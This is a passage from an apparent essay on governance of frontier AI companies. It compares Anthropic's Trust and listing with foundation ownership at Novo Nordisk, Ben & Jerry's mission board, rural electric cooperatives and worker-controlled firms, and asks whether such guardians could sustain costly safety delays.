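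The law professor Roberto Tallarita, who wrote after Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 that AI was testing the limits of corporate governance, discussed Anthropic's filing in Frazier's *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. A listed company can come under pressure even when its shareholders have no power. Public shareholders can't influence Anthropic's trustees directly, but their selling can sway employees, who can see every day what their shares are worth and compare it with what they would have at a rival. If the price halves after a delay, some employees will leave and others will want the delay to end, and at Anthropic those others have a vote that could help the founders defeat the Trust.

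### Five questions for Anthropic

Private investors, notably Amazon and Google, supplied most of the capital, and the public has also invested since November. None of these investors can choose a director. Amazon and Anthropic depend on each other. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Amazon marked up its Anthropic stock by $50.5 billion in a single quarter and had $15 billion left on a facility that expires 30 months after a listing or similar event. Anthropic will listen to a supplier with that much at stake, whatever rights its shares carry.

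The board can replace Amodei, and the Trust can replace most of the board. But the trustees depend on the executives for most of their information, which limits their independence. Nobody outside the Trust appoints trustees, so a group that became complacent could keep appointing its own successors for years.

Anthropic has faced at least three costly choices since the start of 2026. It clearly accepted the risk of a heavy loss over the Pentagon's terms, and it probably gave up little by restricting Mythos. It withdrew its promise to pause before the promise had caused it any loss. Executives led on all three. The Trust's one purpose is to stop the company from doing something its founders want to do, but the trustees did not visibly do that in any of these cases.

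At least part of Anthropic's arrangement is harder to undo than any other in the industry. Dropping PBC status requires approval from the board and a majority of shareholder votes. The Trust elects most of the board and the founders hold most of the votes, so either can block the change. The safety policy has no equivalent protection. The board can rewrite it again at any meeting, and the trustees' only remedy would be to elect a different board.

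## Novo Nordisk and Ben and Jerry's: how mission control has worked in other industries

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people with no share in the profits can overrule investors, but neither company has had its present arrangement for long. Danish companies have used similar arrangements for much longer. A foundation has controlled the Carlsberg brewery since the 1880s, and Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, describes foundation ownership as common in northern Europe, particularly in Denmark. The drug company Novo Nordisk is the best-known example. The American ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a rarer case, in which independent directors were responsible for protecting a social mission from the company's parent. They fought the parent for more than four years and lost their seats.

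### How a foundation controls Novo Nordisk

A foundation-owned firm is a business whose controlling votes belong to a nonprofit foundation. Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin, Ozempic and Wegovy, has B shares that trade in Copenhagen and New York, and A shares that each carry ten times as many votes as a B share. Novo Holdings, which the Novo Nordisk Foundation wholly owns, holds all the A shares. According to Novo Nordisk, the A shares made up 24.07 per cent of the capital and 76.02 per cent of the votes in November 2024. Including its B shares, Novo Holdings had about 28 per cent of the capital and 77 per cent of the votes.

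The Foundation's articles of association oblige it to keep a controlling interest in Novo Nordisk and, according to the company's *Ownership and share model*, forbid it to sell the A shares. A Danish foundation also needs a public authority's consent to change its articles. The rule therefore holds even if a bidder offers far more than the market price, so keeping it could cost the Foundation a lot of money.

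Novo Nordisk can still raise money by selling B shares. If outsiders bought all the new shares, the company could issue about 173 for every 100 that exist now before the Foundation's votes fell to half. The Foundation would then own only about 10 per cent of the capital. The company has seldom needed to sell new shares because sales of its medicines have funded its growth.

Buyers of B shares accept a minority of the votes partly because the Foundation also depends on the company's profits, needing dividends to pay for medical research and other grants. In Hansmann's terms, the cost of contracting with investors is low because the controlling owner wants the company to make money. The OpenAI Foundation holds a similar share of its company, 26 per cent at the restructuring, but its purpose may require it to forgo profits.

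### The Foundation replaces the board

In 2025 Novo Nordisk lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, its share price slumped, and it replaced its chief executive. Fortune (2025) reports that the Foundation then fell out with the board over the pace of change. Helge Lund, the chair, said the board had proposed adding a few new directors while keeping some continuity, but the Foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration".

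On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that seven of its eight shareholder-elected directors would leave, including Lund and his vice chair. On 14 November the shareholders elected the Foundation's candidates, with Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair. Sørensen had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, and Born2Invest reports that he would also continue to chair the Foundation. The four employee-elected directors stayed.

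The Foundation got the board changes it wanted in 24 days. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to reinstate him within five days. The Foundation had already planned who would take over, and the new chair had run Novo Nordisk for sixteen years. The Foundation also wanted the company to compete harder, so investors and staff had less reason to resist than OpenAI's did. The episode is good evidence that a foundation can replace a board when it wants better commercial results, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if it wanted to withdraw a profitable drug.

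### What the research on foundation ownership shows

Economists had reasons to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly. Thomsen, of Copenhagen Business School, lists several in his lecture slides: nobody in charge has a personal profit motive, the foundation has most of its money in one company, no outsider can take over a badly run firm, and managers may end up controlling the foundation meant to supervise them. But Thomsen's early Danish work found that these companies performed as well as those owned by investors or families, and a German study also found that they did well. In 2004 Rose and Thomsen found no difference in risk-adjusted stock returns.

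Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies replace managers less often than other companies, carry less debt, survive longer, and score higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote a figure from this research, that about 60 per cent of foundation-owned companies last forty years, compared with about 10 per cent of others.

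Part of that gap probably arises because founders usually hand a business over to a foundation late in life, once it has succeeded. Suppose that of 1,000 new companies, 400 are still trading after twenty years and 100 after forty. A company whose founder creates a foundation in year twenty is already one of the 400 survivors, a quarter of which would have reached year forty without a foundation. The fair comparison is therefore with 25 per cent, not 10, and perhaps with a higher figure, since a careful founder's company may well have been among the stronger survivors.

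Selection could also explain the low debt. A company that needs a lot of outside money may have to sell control to get it, and then it drops out of the sample. The Danish companies that remain are those whose products brought in enough cash, and their founders may have been unusually patient from the start. Frontier AI developers have raised tens of billions of dollars before making a steady profit, so they resemble the companies that would have dropped out.

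Even so, low debt and patient managers would help a company get through an expensive delay. Equal profitability is harder to interpret. It shows that investors need not do worse under a foundation, but a company that regularly gave up large profits for the public's sake should be less profitable than its rivals. Either these companies seldom make such sacrifices, or some other advantage makes up for the loss.

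IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* comes closer to measuring public benefit. It describes a comparison of foundation-owned, family-owned and investor-owned firms in 28 countries, in which the foundation-owned firms scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. These ratings depend heavily on what companies disclose and which policies they adopt, and many of those policies cost little.

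### Distance between the foundation and the managers

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen avoided some of the selection problem by comparing 113 foundation-owned companies with one another. An earlier version, which Hansmann presented in Amsterdam, used 121 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 (Tinbergen Institute, *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam*, 2012). Hansmann and Thomsen used several features of each company's structure to measure "managerial distance", meaning how far the foundation's board is removed from the people who run the business. Companies with more distance performed better.

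Their explanation is that a distant board sees the company much as an outside investor would. It receives results and proposals in the form that profit-seeking owners would want, so its members become "virtual owners" and judge the managers accordingly. This is harder for a board that shares members with management. Causation could partly run the other way, since a thriving company is more likely to grow big enough to need a holding company and a separate board.

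Distance from the company helps a foundation's board judge profits strictly, because the reports it receives measure profits. To oversee safety, a board would need the same independence but different reports. Anthropic's trustees have the distance but rely on executives to tell them about dangerous models. The OpenAI Foundation has very little distance, because it shares most of its directors with the company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation gave up some of its distance in 2025, when its chair also became the company's chair, although Novo Holdings says this is for a limited period.

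### The board inside Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and wanted it to serve social causes as well as earn profits. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it. To get the deal done, Unilever agreed to an unusual board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reconstructs the board's history from contracts and court papers.

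The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, and the other nine belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only by each other. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for the "essential integrity" of the brand, and it directed the company's charitable giving. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled everything else, including finance, operations and the choice of chief executive. The chief executive had authority over the rest of the staff, so the independent directors could object but couldn't give employees orders.

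DeepMind's founders wanted something similar from Google: independent control over a mission inside a company that someone else funded. This seemed to work at Ben & Jerry's for twenty years, with the directors and Unilever settling their disagreements in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever gave way, according to a lawsuit the directors later brought. If their account is accurate, it is the best evidence that they could make an owner give up money for other people's benefit.

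### Ice cream in the West Bank

The Israeli businessman Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the West Bank settlements. In July 2021 the independent board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided to end the settlement sales over Unilever's objections. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

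The two sides disagreed about the announcement. The chief executive added a sentence promising that the company would stay in Israel by other means, but the board told NBC News that this was not its position. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger could hardly have stopped selling in the settlements while still selling elsewhere.

At least half a dozen American states with laws against boycotting Israel told their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter put the fall in Unilever's market value shortly after the announcement at almost $10 billion. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts it at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Unilever also published disappointing results in the same week as the announcement and failed in a very large takeover bid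 in early 2022. Nobody can therefore say how much of the loss came from the Ben & Jerry's decision, but even a tenth of it would have been a high price for a subsidiary's policy on one market.

In June 2022 Unilever gave Zinger perpetual rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors sued, arguing that only they could approve this. The two sides settled that December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's consent, and later promised $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers.

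The dispute resumed when Unilever refused to fund the groups that Mittal picked. An arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had withheld payments and censored Ben and Jerry's statements on Gaza. Unilever denied censoring anybody.

Unilever then spun off its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, at the end of 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws so that no independent director could serve more than nine years, counting time already served, which removed Mittal and two colleagues. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the parent's two appointees.

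On 21 August 2026 federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), Castel held that the merger agreement gave the directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over who sits on the board. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments. Days later the company named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity it had long funded.

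In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said that the appointments were improper and that the company's heart and soul were at stake. A spokesperson answered that the appointments gave the company the governance the merger agreement required. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum accuses Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behaviour. Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

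### The case against mission guardians

Critics of OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements usually predict that their guardians will do too little because investors, founders and staff will wear them down. Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, argue that guardians may also do too much. They define "Ben & Jerry's risk" as the chance that self-appointed guardians who can override investors will cause "double trouble", hurting investors and defeating their own mission. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

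They reason that a social mission is open-ended. A company can tie a manager's pay to profit, but nobody can write a bonus scheme for benefiting humanity, so guardians have no incentive to do the job well and nobody can dismiss them for doing it badly. Even if the first directors are sensible, their successors may not be, and later boards will face questions the founders never considered. Few people in 2000 would have expected Ben & Jerry's board to fight its parent company over the West Bank.

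Fried and Reiter count only three companies with guardians whose mission could clash sharply with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales in the settlements, but a licensee can now sell there permanently. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, but he came back and most of them left. Anthropic has avoided a crisis so far, and Fried and Reiter think this may be due to its "kill switch", a rule it announced in 2023 that let a large majority of stockholders remove the trustees' powers. They expect few other companies to copy Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI.

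Three companies are a small sample, and the count depends on the definition. When Reuters first sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a single "founders share" to a separate company whose directors protect the independence of Reuters' news. That share can outvote all the others if somebody threatens the principles it protects, and investors have accepted it for four decades. The example suggests that investors will tolerate a guardian with a narrow purpose, though Fried and Reiter could fairly reply that honest news is good for Reuters' business, so the conflict between mission and profit isn't sharp.

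More basically, the arrangement is meant to expose investors to losses. If guardians could never impose a loss on investors, they could never keep a costly safety commitment that investors opposed, and the public would have no more reason to believe the commitment than a promise from the investors themselves. Investors who know about the risk can ask for a lower share price.

Fried and Reiter accept part of this. If guardians had hurt investors but advanced their mission, they write, one might say that the arrangement had worked as intended. They argue that it instead hurt investors without advancing the mission, which is largely right about Ben & Jerry's. But the directors there lost because Unilever controlled the money and the staff and had completed the Israeli deal before they sued. OpenAI's directors lost because Microsoft had the computers and the employees were ready to leave. In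 both cases the guardians could start an expensive fight but lacked the power to win it. The same evidence could therefore support giving guardians more power as easily as giving them less.

More power would make a mistake more damaging, though, and the directors of Ben & Jerry's may well have made one. Fried and Reiter point out that the mission the directors inherited concerned issues like sustainable farming, charity and hormones in milk, and that the company's articles called it nonpartisan. A company can limit this danger by giving guardians authority over only a narrow subject. The OpenAI Foundation's committee, for example, can halt a release only on grounds of safety or security. Fried and Reiter doubt that this narrows the committee's authority much, because most AI projects raise safety questions.

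The kill switch protects investors at the public's expense. Fried and Reiter expect that investors would not use it if humanity were really in danger, because they would agree with the guardians or fear the public's reaction. But the probability of disaster will often be small. In the earlier example, a delay that cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point was worth $1 billion to the public but left the owners $300 million worse off. Those owners could honestly believe that the guardians were being unreasonable, and the guardians, knowing this, might never propose the delay.

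### How close either case comes to a safety promise

Novo Nordisk's mission and its profits seldom conflict. The Foundation's objectives are to provide a stable basis for the companies it controls and to fund research, hospital care and humanitarian work. Fried and Reiter observe that nearly all of this depends on the company doing well. Drug regulators also settle many of the hardest safety questions before a medicine goes on sale, so the Foundation rarely has to decide whether to give up money to avoid harming patients. Frontier AI developers have no such regulator to settle safety questions before they sell their products.

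Ben & Jerry's directors faced conflicts with profit, but these were political or local. People disagree about whether leaving the West Bank would have done any good, whereas nearly everybody would agree that an AI model should not help start an epidemic, so a board defending a safety rule might find more support among investors and the public. However, it would also find it harder to show that the rule worked, because when a precaution succeeds, the harm never happens. Unilever had little enough at stake in Ben & Jerry's to get rid of the whole business, but the owners of a frontier developer could not do that without giving up the profits they had invested for.

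| Question | Novo Nordisk | Ben & Jerry's |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the capital, and what control did they get? | Holders of B shares, who have about 23 per cent of the votes apart from the Foundation's | Unilever and then Magnum, which control money, operations and the chief executive |
| Who can replace the decision-makers? | The Foundation, which did so in 2025 | The independent directors chose their own successors until Magnum changed the bylaws |
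| What costly choice arose? | No known conflict over safety | Whether to close a factory in 2008; whether to leave the West Bank in 2021 |
| Did the company pay the cost? | No such test | Apparently in 2008; in 2022 Unilever reversed the decision |
| Who can undo the arrangement? | The Foundation, with the Danish authorities' consent | The parent company, unless a court stops it |

Magnum changed the rules on who could sit on the independent board without abolishing it, and the directors then learned that they had no right to sue over most of what followed. A developer that wants its guardians to last would have to protect the eligibility rules and the right to go to court, as well as the number of seats. According to Fried and Reiter, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation before the listing generally required the Trust's consent to change the size of the board. Such a rule alone would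 not prevent a term limit.

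## Rural electric cooperatives: customers who own a capital-heavy industry

The guardians at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's lost their fights because other people supplied the money and directed the staff. A cooperative is owned by its customers, suppliers or workers, so it has no separate investors to overrule them. These owners share control and surplus according to membership or use, not capital invested. Several writers have proposed running AI developers partly or wholly as cooperatives, so that the people who build or use the models decide how carefully to proceed. No frontier developer is a cooperative, mainly because cooperatives have trouble raising large sums. American farmers got around that problem in the 1930s, when they built an electricity industry with hardly any capital of their own.

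### Why cooperatives run short of money

An ordinary company that needs $1 billion can raise it from anyone with money to invest. A cooperative usually has to raise it from its members and asks each, in fairness, to contribute in proportion to use. A farmer who delivers 2 per cent of a dairy cooperative's milk supplies 2 per cent of its capital, even if she is deep in debt, while her rich neighbour who keeps no cows supplies nothing.

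The economist Constantine Iliopoulos lists three problems that make members of farm cooperatives reluctant to invest even when they have the money. One is free riding. A farmer who joins later gets the same price for her milk as the members who paid for the dairy, so nobody is keen to pay first. Another is the portfolio problem. A bad year for milk hurts both the farm and the dairy, and members can't sell their stake in the dairy to buy something safer.

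The third, the horizon problem, arises when an investment's benefits outlast a member's time in the cooperative. Suppose a new plant costs each member $1,000 and then saves each of them $200 a year for ten years. A farmer who will retire in four years gets back only $800, so she votes against it. A shareholder with the same plans would vote for it, because she could sell her shares to someone who would pay for the remaining $1,200 in savings. Safety precautions also cost money now and bring benefits later, if at all, so members who expect to leave soon have a reason to vote against them too.

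Borrowing only partly solves this. Suppose a power station costs $100 million but would sell for $40 million if its owner failed, because it suits only one place and one purpose. A bank that lent the full cost could lose $60 million, so it will want the owners to put in about $60 million of their own money, which would cover losses before the bank lost anything.

Owners with different interests also struggle to make decisions together, especially decisions that would hurt one of them. Hansmann notes that hardware shops often own their supplier, whereas fast-food outlets seldom own their franchisor. A likely reason is that a fast-food chain must be ready to expel an outlet that lets its standards slip, and co-owners expect equal treatment. Safety may similarly require an AI developer to cut off a customer who misuses a model, which would be harder if that customer were an owner with a vote.

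### The farms that private companies left out

In the early 1930s about 90 per cent of urban areas in the United States had reliable electricity, compared with about 10 per cent of rural ones. *Democracy and Dysfunction* (Jeter, Thomas and Wells, 2018) traces how cooperatives came to serve rural areas. Power companies had run trial lines near Red Wing, Minnesota, and in parts of Alabama, and concluded that farms could not repay the cost of connecting them. Where the companies did serve farmers, they charged about twice the city rate. Farmers had set up roughly fifty cooperatives, typically with 50 to 200 families each, and many had failed.

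President Roosevelt's government created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in 1935 with $100 million to spend. Its first head, Morris Cooke, wanted to lend nearly all of it to private power companies, which had the engineers and equipment. The companies asked for $113 million to connect 351,000 customers, including 247,000 farms, when more than 5 million farms had no power. They also would not guarantee their rates. Cooke then found that many city-owned utilities had no legal right to expand into the countryside, so cooperatives were the remaining option.

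Hansmann's theory explains why cooperatives suited rural electricity, but the government chose them because nobody else would do the job. Farmers were slow to organize. By mid-1937 the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) could find qualified borrowers for only $59 million of the $150 million it had to lend, so its staff began setting up cooperatives themselves. Within three years of the 1936 law that made the agency permanent, 417 cooperatives were serving about 288,000 households. By the mid-1950s more than nine in ten farms had electricity.

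### What stood in for the missing capital

The REA lent cooperatives the full cost of their lines, so members did not have to put up the equity that a bank would have required. It charged about 3 per cent interest, while a private lender would have charged at least 6. The private companies' proposal works out at about $322 per customer, or between $7,000 and $8,000 in today's money. Repaying $322 over 25 years costs about $18.50 a year at 3 per cent and $25 at 6 per cent, and that difference mattered to a poor farm household in the Depression.

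The loans came with close supervision. The REA's lawyers drafted the cooperatives' articles of incorporation, its engineers helped design and run the lines, and its auditors checked the books. Jeter and colleagues quote a study from the early 1940s that came close to calling the cooperatives "district offices in an organization of which REA is the home office".

Lenders could also count on the customers' continued business, because a farmhouse can't move and nobody was going to build a second line to it. The members wanted much the same thing, cheap and reliable power for a house and a farm. Hansmann thinks city dwellers rarely formed electric cooperatives partly because their needs differed too much.

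Later the cooperatives wanted to own power stations, which cost far more than lines, so groups of local cooperatives set up larger ones to generate power and sell it to them wholesale. Each local cooperative signed an "all-requirements" contract, a promise to buy all its power from the larger one at least until the government's loan was due to be paid off. If the power station cost more than planned, the larger cooperative's board could raise the price and its members had to pay. The lender had a claim on decades of farmers' electricity bills, so it didn't need to worry much about the station's resale value.

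Under this arrangement, the government approved about $29 billion of electricity loans and guarantees between 1979 and 1983 alone, nearly all for cooperatives. Testifying for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, Calbom (1998) reported in *Rural Utilities Service* that 55 wholesale cooperatives owed about $22.5 billion in September 1996, an average of roughly $400 million each. All but nine generated power. According to Jeter and colleagues, the country's 897 electric cooperatives now own 42 per cent of its power lines and deliver about 11 per cent of its electricity.

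### Cajun Electric and the cost of nuclear power

In the 1970s many wholesale cooperatives expected demand to keep growing and invested in large power stations, often by taking a minority share in a nuclear plant. Cajun Electric, which supplied cooperatives in Louisiana, built a coal-fired station and bought 30 per cent of the River Bend nuclear plant. River Bend ran late and over budget, and demand did not grow as expected. When Cajun asked to raise its prices, the state's Public Service Commission ordered it to lower them. Cajun could no longer make its loan payments and filed for bankruptcy in December 1994, owing the federal government about $4.2 billion. By 1997 officials were considering writing off as much as $3 billion of that debt.

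Calbom counted thirteen wholesale cooperatives in financial trouble, which together owed $10.5 billion, nearly half of all government lending to wholesale cooperatives. Ten of the thirteen had invested in nuclear plants. Another cooperative had already left the loan programme after taking a share in a nuclear plant whose estimated cost rose from $430 million in 1976 to $3.9 billion at completion in 1987. The cooperative paid the government $237 million, and the government forgave the remaining $982 million of its debt. Calbom attributes part of the plant's extra cost to tighter safety rules after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the rest to inflation and to interest that accumulated during delays.

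The cooperatives had thin reserves because they set their prices to cover costs and kept almost no profit. An investor-owned utility in the same position can stop paying dividends, and its shareholders take the first loss. The cooperatives had a government lender in place of shareholders, so taxpayers took the loss. Write-offs helped cut the troubled share of these loans to 31 per cent by September 1998, according to the GAO. Thin reserves still make borrowing more expensive for cooperatives. *Ownership Structure and Performances*, a study of American utilities from 2001 to 2014, finds that cooperatives paid more for debt than investor-owned companies and had little access to outside equity.

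The long contracts provided less security than they appeared to. Seven of the thirteen troubled cooperatives needed a state commission's permission to raise prices, and commissions often refused, sometimes when the increase would have paid for plants they had earlier approved. Some local cooperatives went to court to escape their contracts and buy cheaper power elsewhere.

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint body set up by public utilities in Washington State, had an even more expensive failure. It started five nuclear plants in the 1970s and finished one. Its estimate of the total cost of all five rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion. For two of the plants, 88 utilities had promised to pay their share whether or not the plants produced power. In 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that the Washington utilities had lacked the authority to make that promise. The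 system then defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest default by an American public body until then.

### What each member of an AI cooperative would owe

A frontier developer needs far more money than a rural power company. Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion according to *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (Ruwitch, 2026), and $68.5 billion according to the Basis Desk item. If Anthropic had been a cooperative, its members would have had to find that money. The sums below use the higher figure, and each would be about a sixth smaller with the lower one.

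| Who the members are | How many | Each member's equal share of $81.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, on a low guess | 5,000 | $16.3 million |
| Employees, on a high guess | 10,000 | $8.1 million |
| Business customers | 300,000 | $271,000 |
| Customers paying over $1 million a year | 1,000 | $81.3 million |

Published counts of Anthropic's customers are approximate. Anthropic (2025) reported more than 300,000 business customers when it announced a funding round that September. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) counted more than 1,000 customers spending over $1 million a year in June 2026. Employee ownership looks unworkable on these figures. Many of Anthropic's staff may hold shares worth millions, but they received those shares as pay, while outside investors supplied the cash.

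Customers look more promising if they pay by use, as members of a cooperative normally would. Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 annualizes to $68 billion, so raising $81.3 billion would take about $1.20 for every dollar customers spend in a year. Someone with a $20-a-month subscription would owe about $290, and a company that spends $5 million a year would owe about $6 million. Few would pay this gladly, but it would be possible for most, and a subscriber's share is much smaller than the debt a farm household took on in the 1930s.

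The harder part would be getting customers to commit for long enough. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is nearly twelve years of revenue at the present rate, or about four if revenue tripled. The rural cooperatives would have covered such an obligation with all-requirements contracts. Here, that would mean a business promising to buy all its AI from one developer for years, without knowing whether the models would stay good. Most businesses can switch to a rival's model quickly, and many already use several. Customers who can leave so easily are poor security for a loan and have less need to own their supplier.

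A government could lend the money instead, as the REA did. Interest on $81.3 billion would be about $2.4 billion a year at 3 per cent, half the amount at 6 per cent. A public lender could also write safety conditions into the loan, as the REA wrote its borrowers' articles of incorporation. But it would have the most influence while the developer needed the next loan, and much less once the developer owed too much to be allowed to fail. Calbom found that the rural lender had never foreclosed on any borrower.

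### A cooperative of a few giants

A cooperative could raise enough capital if its members were large enough. Four big cloud companies could have covered Anthropic's share sale with about $20 billion each, or ten governments with about $8 billion each. For Alphabet, a $20 billion share would be about 11 per cent of the $180 billion to $190 billion in capital spending it expects for the year, according to the Miami Herald's *Alphabet plans to raise $80B for AI goals, Berkshire to invest $10B*.

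Supporters of shared ownership often cite Visa's years as a cooperative of banks. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of proposals for democratizing AI companies, credits Visa's founder, Dee Hock, with persuading Bank of America to give up the card. It also points to the Associated Press, a news cooperative that American newspapers founded in the nineteenth century and that people of different politics still trust.

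Banks could share ownership of Visa because they competed for cardholders but all needed the same network. The cloud companies sell AI models, or invest in companies that do, so a developer they owned jointly would make the product they compete to sell. Alphabet would have little reason to want it to outdo Google DeepMind. Competition authorities might also object. MasterCard, another cooperative of banks, sold shares to the public in 2006 under threat of an antitrust case over banks' ownership of both MasterCard and Visa, and Visa also came to be owned by investors.

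Cloud companies would also be odd guardians of safety, because they sell computing power and a pause in training would idle some of their machines. Governments have better reasons to care, since they answer to at least some of the people an accident would hurt and would pay for much of the damage. But they also want military and economic advantage over each other, unlike the members of a wheat cooperative.

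### The case for giving workers the vote

Griffin's *Who should control AI?* (2025) makes the most persuasive case for worker control because its proposal doesn't require workers to buy the company. They can hold a majority of the votes if investors will accept shares with fewer votes. With ten votes for each employee's share and one for everyone else's, employees need only about 9.1 per cent of the shares. Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers living cells, adopted this arrangement when it went public in 2021. Shares revert to one vote each when an employee leaves or sells them, so control stays with the people who work there.

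Ginkgo's founders still hold most of the employees' shares, but the arrangement has lasted at the delivery company UPS. When UPS listed in 1999, present and former employees held 90 per cent of the stock. Griffin reports that employees now hold about 15 per cent of the shares and 64 per cent of the votes, and have defeated every attempt by investors to end the extra votes.

Workers also know things that trustees and customers don't. Griffin points out that employees exposed Theranos's false claims about its blood tests and Enron's accounting fraud. At a frontier developer, the engineers who test a model may well be the first to see that it is dangerous. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, argues that chief executives will behave better from the start if they know the staff can replace the board.

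Borzaga and Tortia (2015), in *Co-operation as coordination mechanism*, argue that the usual theory counts the costs of cooperatives carefully but neglects their benefits, and that members who trust one another can get things done without orders or prices. For example, worker cooperatives can protect jobs in a slump by cutting everyone's pay. The same trust might make an engineer more willing to report a danger that her colleagues would prefer to ignore, though she might equally keep quiet out of loyalty to them. The trust that Borzaga and Tortia describe depends on people returning each other's favours, and it doesn't include the strangers whom an accident would hurt.

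Hansmann is more sceptical because worker ownership has mostly succeeded in firms like the law partnership mentioned earlier, where workers do similar jobs and the firm needs little capital. Even there, partners go to great lengths to avoid quarrels over money. Leading law firms once divided profits strictly by age, which gave nobody a financial reason to work harder. Advertising agencies, medical practices and investment banks have moved towards investor ownership in recent decades. Hansmann suggests that investment banks may have done so partly because they came to need more capital.

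The popularity of shares with few or no votes weakens one part of this objection. Investors will pay $83 a share for almost no say in Anthropic, so workers could have control without supplying the capital, at least at a developer that investors are eager to own. Hansmann's point that workers have differing interests is harder to answer. At a frontier developer, researchers who have held shares since the early days, salespeople on commission and support staff who joined last month would agree on little except perhaps that the share price should rise.

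The Collective Intelligence Project proposes more modest steps. Workers could have committees with a formal say over decisions that managers now make alone, or seats on the board, as German law requires at large companies. A council of experts and ordinary citizens could also hold a board seat. The Project concedes that employees may lack the necessary information and can't always be relied on to act in the public interest when a small elite stands to make a lot of money. The letter that nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed in 2023, with a lucrative share sale pending, supports the second point.

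### Would the members vote for a costly delay?

In the earlier example, a three-month delay left a developer's owners $300 million worse off. If 5,000 employees owned that developer equally, each would lose $60,000. Suppose an accident would also cost each of them $1 million in lost earnings. Cutting its probability by one percentage point is then worth $10,000 to each employee, so the delay would still leave them $50,000 worse off. Some would vote for it on principle, and highly paid engineers can better afford to do that than most people, but a majority might not be willing to give up that much.

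If 300,000 business customers owned the developer, the delay would cost each of them $1,000, plus whatever they lost by waiting three months for a better model. At that price, more owners could afford to support the delay on principle. Some would also be victims of an accident, since hospitals and banks buy AI models and are among the most likely targets if criminals use one to break into computer systems. The delay would pay for itself if the accident cost members, as victims, about $30 billion that they could not recover from the developer. A loss that large is conceivable for an attack on business software, but much less so for an epidemic, which would mostly harm people who are not members.

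However, a member with only $1,000 at stake has little reason to find out what the developer is doing. Rural cooperatives had this problem from the beginning. Their founders hoped that farmers would run them as small democracies, with one vote each however much power they used. Jeter and colleagues describe how few members took part and many boards in effect chose their own successors. Officers hired relatives, and directors did business with their own cooperatives. Equal voting made things worse because no member could gather enough votes to hold managers to account. A user-owned AI developer would have members all over the world, hardly any of whom could inspect its product, so its managers would probably decide on safety much as they pleased. They may still be cautious, as managers of customer-owned savings banks often were, because they would gain little from a successful gamble.

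When customers did pay attention, it was usually because of the price. At one cooperative with a late and expensive nuclear plant, Calbom reports "extreme unrest" among the local cooperatives that had to buy its power. In 1981 voters in Washington State approved a measure requiring public votes before agencies could borrow more for large power plants, although federal courts later struck it down. These customers mostly objected to bad forecasts and interest charges, and hardly any voted on safety as such. But safety rules had added to the cost, and few people who get a high bill will ask how much of it paid for safety.

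### Five questions for the electric cooperatives

The federal government supplied most of the capital, and in return the wholesale cooperatives needed its approval for their prices and the length of their contracts. This gave the government influence without ownership, and it used that influence mostly to protect its loans. It couldn't always protect them, because state commissions could overrule prices it had approved.

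The members can replace the board, and the board can dismiss the manager. Most cooperatives do not allow proxy voting, so members generally have to attend the annual meeting to vote, and few do. An AI developer with customers on every continent would have to let them vote from home, which might raise turnout but would not make them better informed.

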